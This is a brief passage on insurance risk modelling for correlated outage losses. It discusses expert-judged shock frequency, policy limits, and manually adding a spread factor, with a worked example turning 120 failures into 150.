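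Expert judgement is the only source so far that gives an insurer a shock frequency, and the insurer has almost no way to check it. Experts can give better-tested opinions on the share hit and the loss per failure, because ordinary outages provide feedback on both. Policy limits cap the part of each loss that the insurer pays. Neither the scenarios nor the contract terms include the spread factor, but an analyst can add it by hand. With R at 0.2, the 120 failures from the faulty release would become 120/(1 − 0.2), or 150.
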